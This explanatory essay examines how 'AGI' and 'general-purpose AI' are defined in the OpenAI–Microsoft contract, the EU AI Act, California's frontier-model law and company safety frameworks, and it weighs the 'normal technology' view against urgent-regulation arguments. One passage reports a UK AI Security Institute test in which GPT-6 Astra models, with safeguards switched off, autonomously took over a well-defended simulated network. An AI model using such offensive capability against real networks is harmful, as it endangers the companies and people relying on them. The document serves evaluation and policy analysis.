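Microsoft had good reason to worry, because the two companies would have had opposing financial interests in whether AGI had been reached. Suppose OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it until AGI was verified (both numbers are invented). Verifying AGI one year earlier would then save OpenAI $10 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount.

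A neutral panel can remove this conflict of interest, but it can't make the term clearer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that the companies published no definition, criteria or list of panel members. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called AGI "not a super useful term", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called claiming such a milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

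OpenAI had also written in March 2025 that the first AGI would be just one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the panel would have had to pick one model from the series and explain why the one before it didn't count, and honest experts could easily have disagreed about which model to pick.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. In September, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports that reading. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right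 to sell OpenAI's models and, in exchange, stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them.

A date and a cap are much better triggers for a payment than AGI, because both companies can tell when they have reached them. Brockman could therefore announce the "AGI era" without starting a dispute over money. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have put the payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights at risk.

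But the new terms no longer serve the original purpose, because nothing in the announcement keeps AGI out of commercial use. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 however capable the models become. If companies want a contractual right to be conditional on what AI can do, they have to specify the ability, the test, who runs it and what happens if they disagree about the result. This takes more work than writing "AGI", and the parties may discover in the process that they never agreed on what they meant by it.

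### What "general-purpose" means in EU law

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models without using the idea of AGI. *General-purpose AI models*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the Act's definition. Such a model shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be part of many other products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

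Unlike the DeepMind levels, the Act gives no percentile or comparison group for "competently". The European Commission's guidance instead uses a proxy that is easier to check. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

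As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards, therefore reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

A model can be "general" under this law and still be far from "human-level". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the same rule, its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, so it would pass the Commission's test. Yet *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it got only 29% of two-digit multiplications right.

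The low bar makes sense given what the law requires. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and give information to companies that build on the models. A company that builds a medical product on somebody else's model needs to know the model's limits, especially if the model is mediocre.

Compute is only a rough guide to breadth, so the guidance allows exceptions. The law firm Freshfields says models that only transcribe speech or upscale images are too narrow to qualify, however much compute their training used. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is broad enough. The Commission had first proposed a threshold ten times lower. Even with the higher one, The Stack reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be, far more than anyone would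 call AGI.

### Systemic risk in the EU and frontier models in California

The AI Act puts general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" in a separate category, models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces the Act's explanation of "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

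This standard compares models only with each other, so the best models would meet it even if all models were poor. The same models would still qualify if every model became twice as capable. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the standard doesn't show how any model compares with a person.

The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The Commission can also add a model that was trained with less computing.

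The compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it, while the most advanced models keep improving. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. More developers may therefore have to argue that their models are no longer among the best. A model trained with compute below the threshold could also match the leading models, and the Commission would then have to notice it.

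California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also uses a compute threshold. It defines a frontier model as a broadly usable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

| | EU general-purpose model | EU model with systemic risk | California frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²³ operations, as a guideline | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | More than 10²⁶ |
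| Size that reaches this with 17 trillion tokens | 1 billion parameters | 100 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
| Exceptions | Narrow models are out; broad ones below the line can be in | Developers can contest it; the Commission can add models | Some duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data | Also test for dangers, reduce them, report incidents and secure the model | Report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework |

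The California law is more specific than the European one about the harm it is meant to prevent. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, a standard that compares the model with people on only one ability.

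Neither law depends on whether anyone has built AGI, so a court ruling on whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI would not change OpenAI's duties under these provisions.

### Thresholds for specific dangers

A regulator can use compute to identify roughly which models deserve attention, but not to determine what they can do. For that, AI companies' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a law or company policy requires extra safeguards. The company lists the dangers it worries about, describes the level of ability that would make each one serious, tests its models for that level and commits to safeguards for any model that reaches it.

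The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds for each. A model rated "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too.

GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin reports that businesses in a special programme got the model first, that OpenAI planned a version with added guardrails for paying ChatGPT users, and that both versions block the most advanced hacking abilities. Altman said the release had taken longer than he had hoped. So the cybersecurity rating affected who could use the model and for what, but Brockman's statement that it was AGI did not.

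The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published strong evidence for the rating on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* describes tests on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

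The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore doesn't show that a ChatGPT user could do the same to a real company, but it shows what the safeguards need to prevent and what someone who stole the model might be able to do with it.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also one of the models that did none of Epoch AI's tasks to an employee's standard, and its hacking ability would make little difference to its general rating on the DeepMind scale. A safety rule that applied only to AGI might well have left it out, even though it can break into a well-defended network for little money.

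Unreliability also gives people only limited protection from misuse. If a model succeeds at an attack 30% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Failed attacks can alert defenders, so the real chance may be lower.

Capability thresholds have problems too, because companies write their own and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has crossed one. The US government reviewed Astra before release, but Constantin points out that this review is voluntary and isn't official clearance. Constantin also notes that the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once it is on the market.

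The evidence can also be unclear. In May 2025, Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but it put stronger protections in place because it couldn't rule this out. That is a sensible way to handle doubt about a safeguard, but it wouldn't have suited the AGI clause, because Microsoft would have been unlikely to give up billions of dollars just because nobody could rule out AGI.

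A list of thresholds can also miss dangers that nobody thought to include, or that come from the breadth of AI's abilities. If AI could do nearly all office work, the effects on employment and on who holds power could be enormous even if no single ability were dangerous. Governments preparing for that need to know how general AI is, and measures such as the automation rate are more relevant than a hacking test.

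### The costs of getting it wrong

People who overstate how general AI is may hand over work too early. A manager who hears that a model is "generally intelligent" will reasonably assume that it notices its own mistakes, as nearly all employees she would describe that way do. She may then cut the checking that made the model's work usable. The tax agent's answer to Anna was correct and fluent but left out her deadline, and an office that had stopped reviewing such answers would not have known about the omission until Anna reported it.

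Understating what AI can do can delay preparation. Someone who knew only Epoch's results might conclude that AI is an assistant whose work needs a lot of editing, and see no urgent need to improve a company's network security. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months apart, and only one of them succeeded against the institute's hardest network. Few organisations can replace old systems and retrain staff in two months, so those that wait for proof of a dangerous ability will often act too late.

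One label can't settle when to take every precaution, because precautions differ in cost. Suppose a precaution costs a and prevents a loss of L that would otherwise occur with probability p. It is worth taking if pL is greater than a. If the possible loss is $50 million, a $1 million security upgrade is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 2%, but closing a service at a cost of $40 million requires a probability above 80%. If a rule tied both to the arrival of AGI, the upgrade would come far too late, and the service might be closed for no good reason.

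The formula is less helpful for disasters that have never happened, because nobody knows p or L to within a factor of ten. Much of the AI policy debate is about what to do when p and L are this uncertain.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world about as profoundly and as slowly as electricity did. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Fast progress on methods does little to speed up adoption, especially where dangerous mistakes give organisations good reason to be careful.

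In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI would not have sudden economic effects on reaching any particular level of ability. On this view, the date AGI arrives doesn't matter much. They expect people to keep control of AI and to spend more of their working time directing and checking it. Demirer and colleagues found that AI increased coding far more than software releases, which partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan.

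Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that AI would become meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events. The statistical tie between bots and professional forecasters on Metaculus in the summer of 2026 is compatible with this prediction, but a clear and lasting lead for the bots would count against it.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues for safety policies that help under many different forecasts, and warns against those that make sense only if superintelligence is near. Its main example of a bad policy is restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies, because this concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if one of those companies fails. It favours resilience, which means helping society absorb harm through stronger defences, better incident reporting and more research on how people actually use AI.

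The cyber results are difficult for this position. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect gradual change in hospitals and banks, where managers, lawyers and regulators have to agree, but attackers can use AI without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that tools for finding security holes tend to favour defenders, who can use them first and fix what they find. This may be true of large software companies. But a fix protects only those who install it, and small firms and town councils are slow to do so for the same reasons they are slow to adopt AI.

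The opposing case is that governments should act before general systems arrive because there may be little time afterwards. This depends heavily on whether AI speeds up AI research. If it does, as METR thinks has begun to happen at Anthropic, abilities could improve much faster than institutions can respond. Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent this, because AI companies can adopt their own tools in days. Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that other organisations would be slow to adopt the better models, which would delay any change to the economy. That answer is fairly convincing about jobs and productivity, but less so about weapons, hacking or a company losing control of its own model.

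TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes a July 2026 essay in which Hassabis describes AGI as "probably only a few short years away" and calls for urgent action on its risks. He has also proposed a standards body for advanced AI. He has an interest in the matter because his company could easily afford to meet standards that might be hard on smaller rivals, though it would also have to follow them.

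A standards body wouldn't have to decide whether Hassabis is right about AGI. It could set common tests for hacking or weapons, have outsiders run them and publish the results before a model's release, which neither the EU nor the US requires now. Narayanan and Kapoor could support much of this as a way to learn more about the risks. They would probably disagree with Hassabis if the body could also decide who may build or release a powerful model, because its mistakes would then do much more harm.
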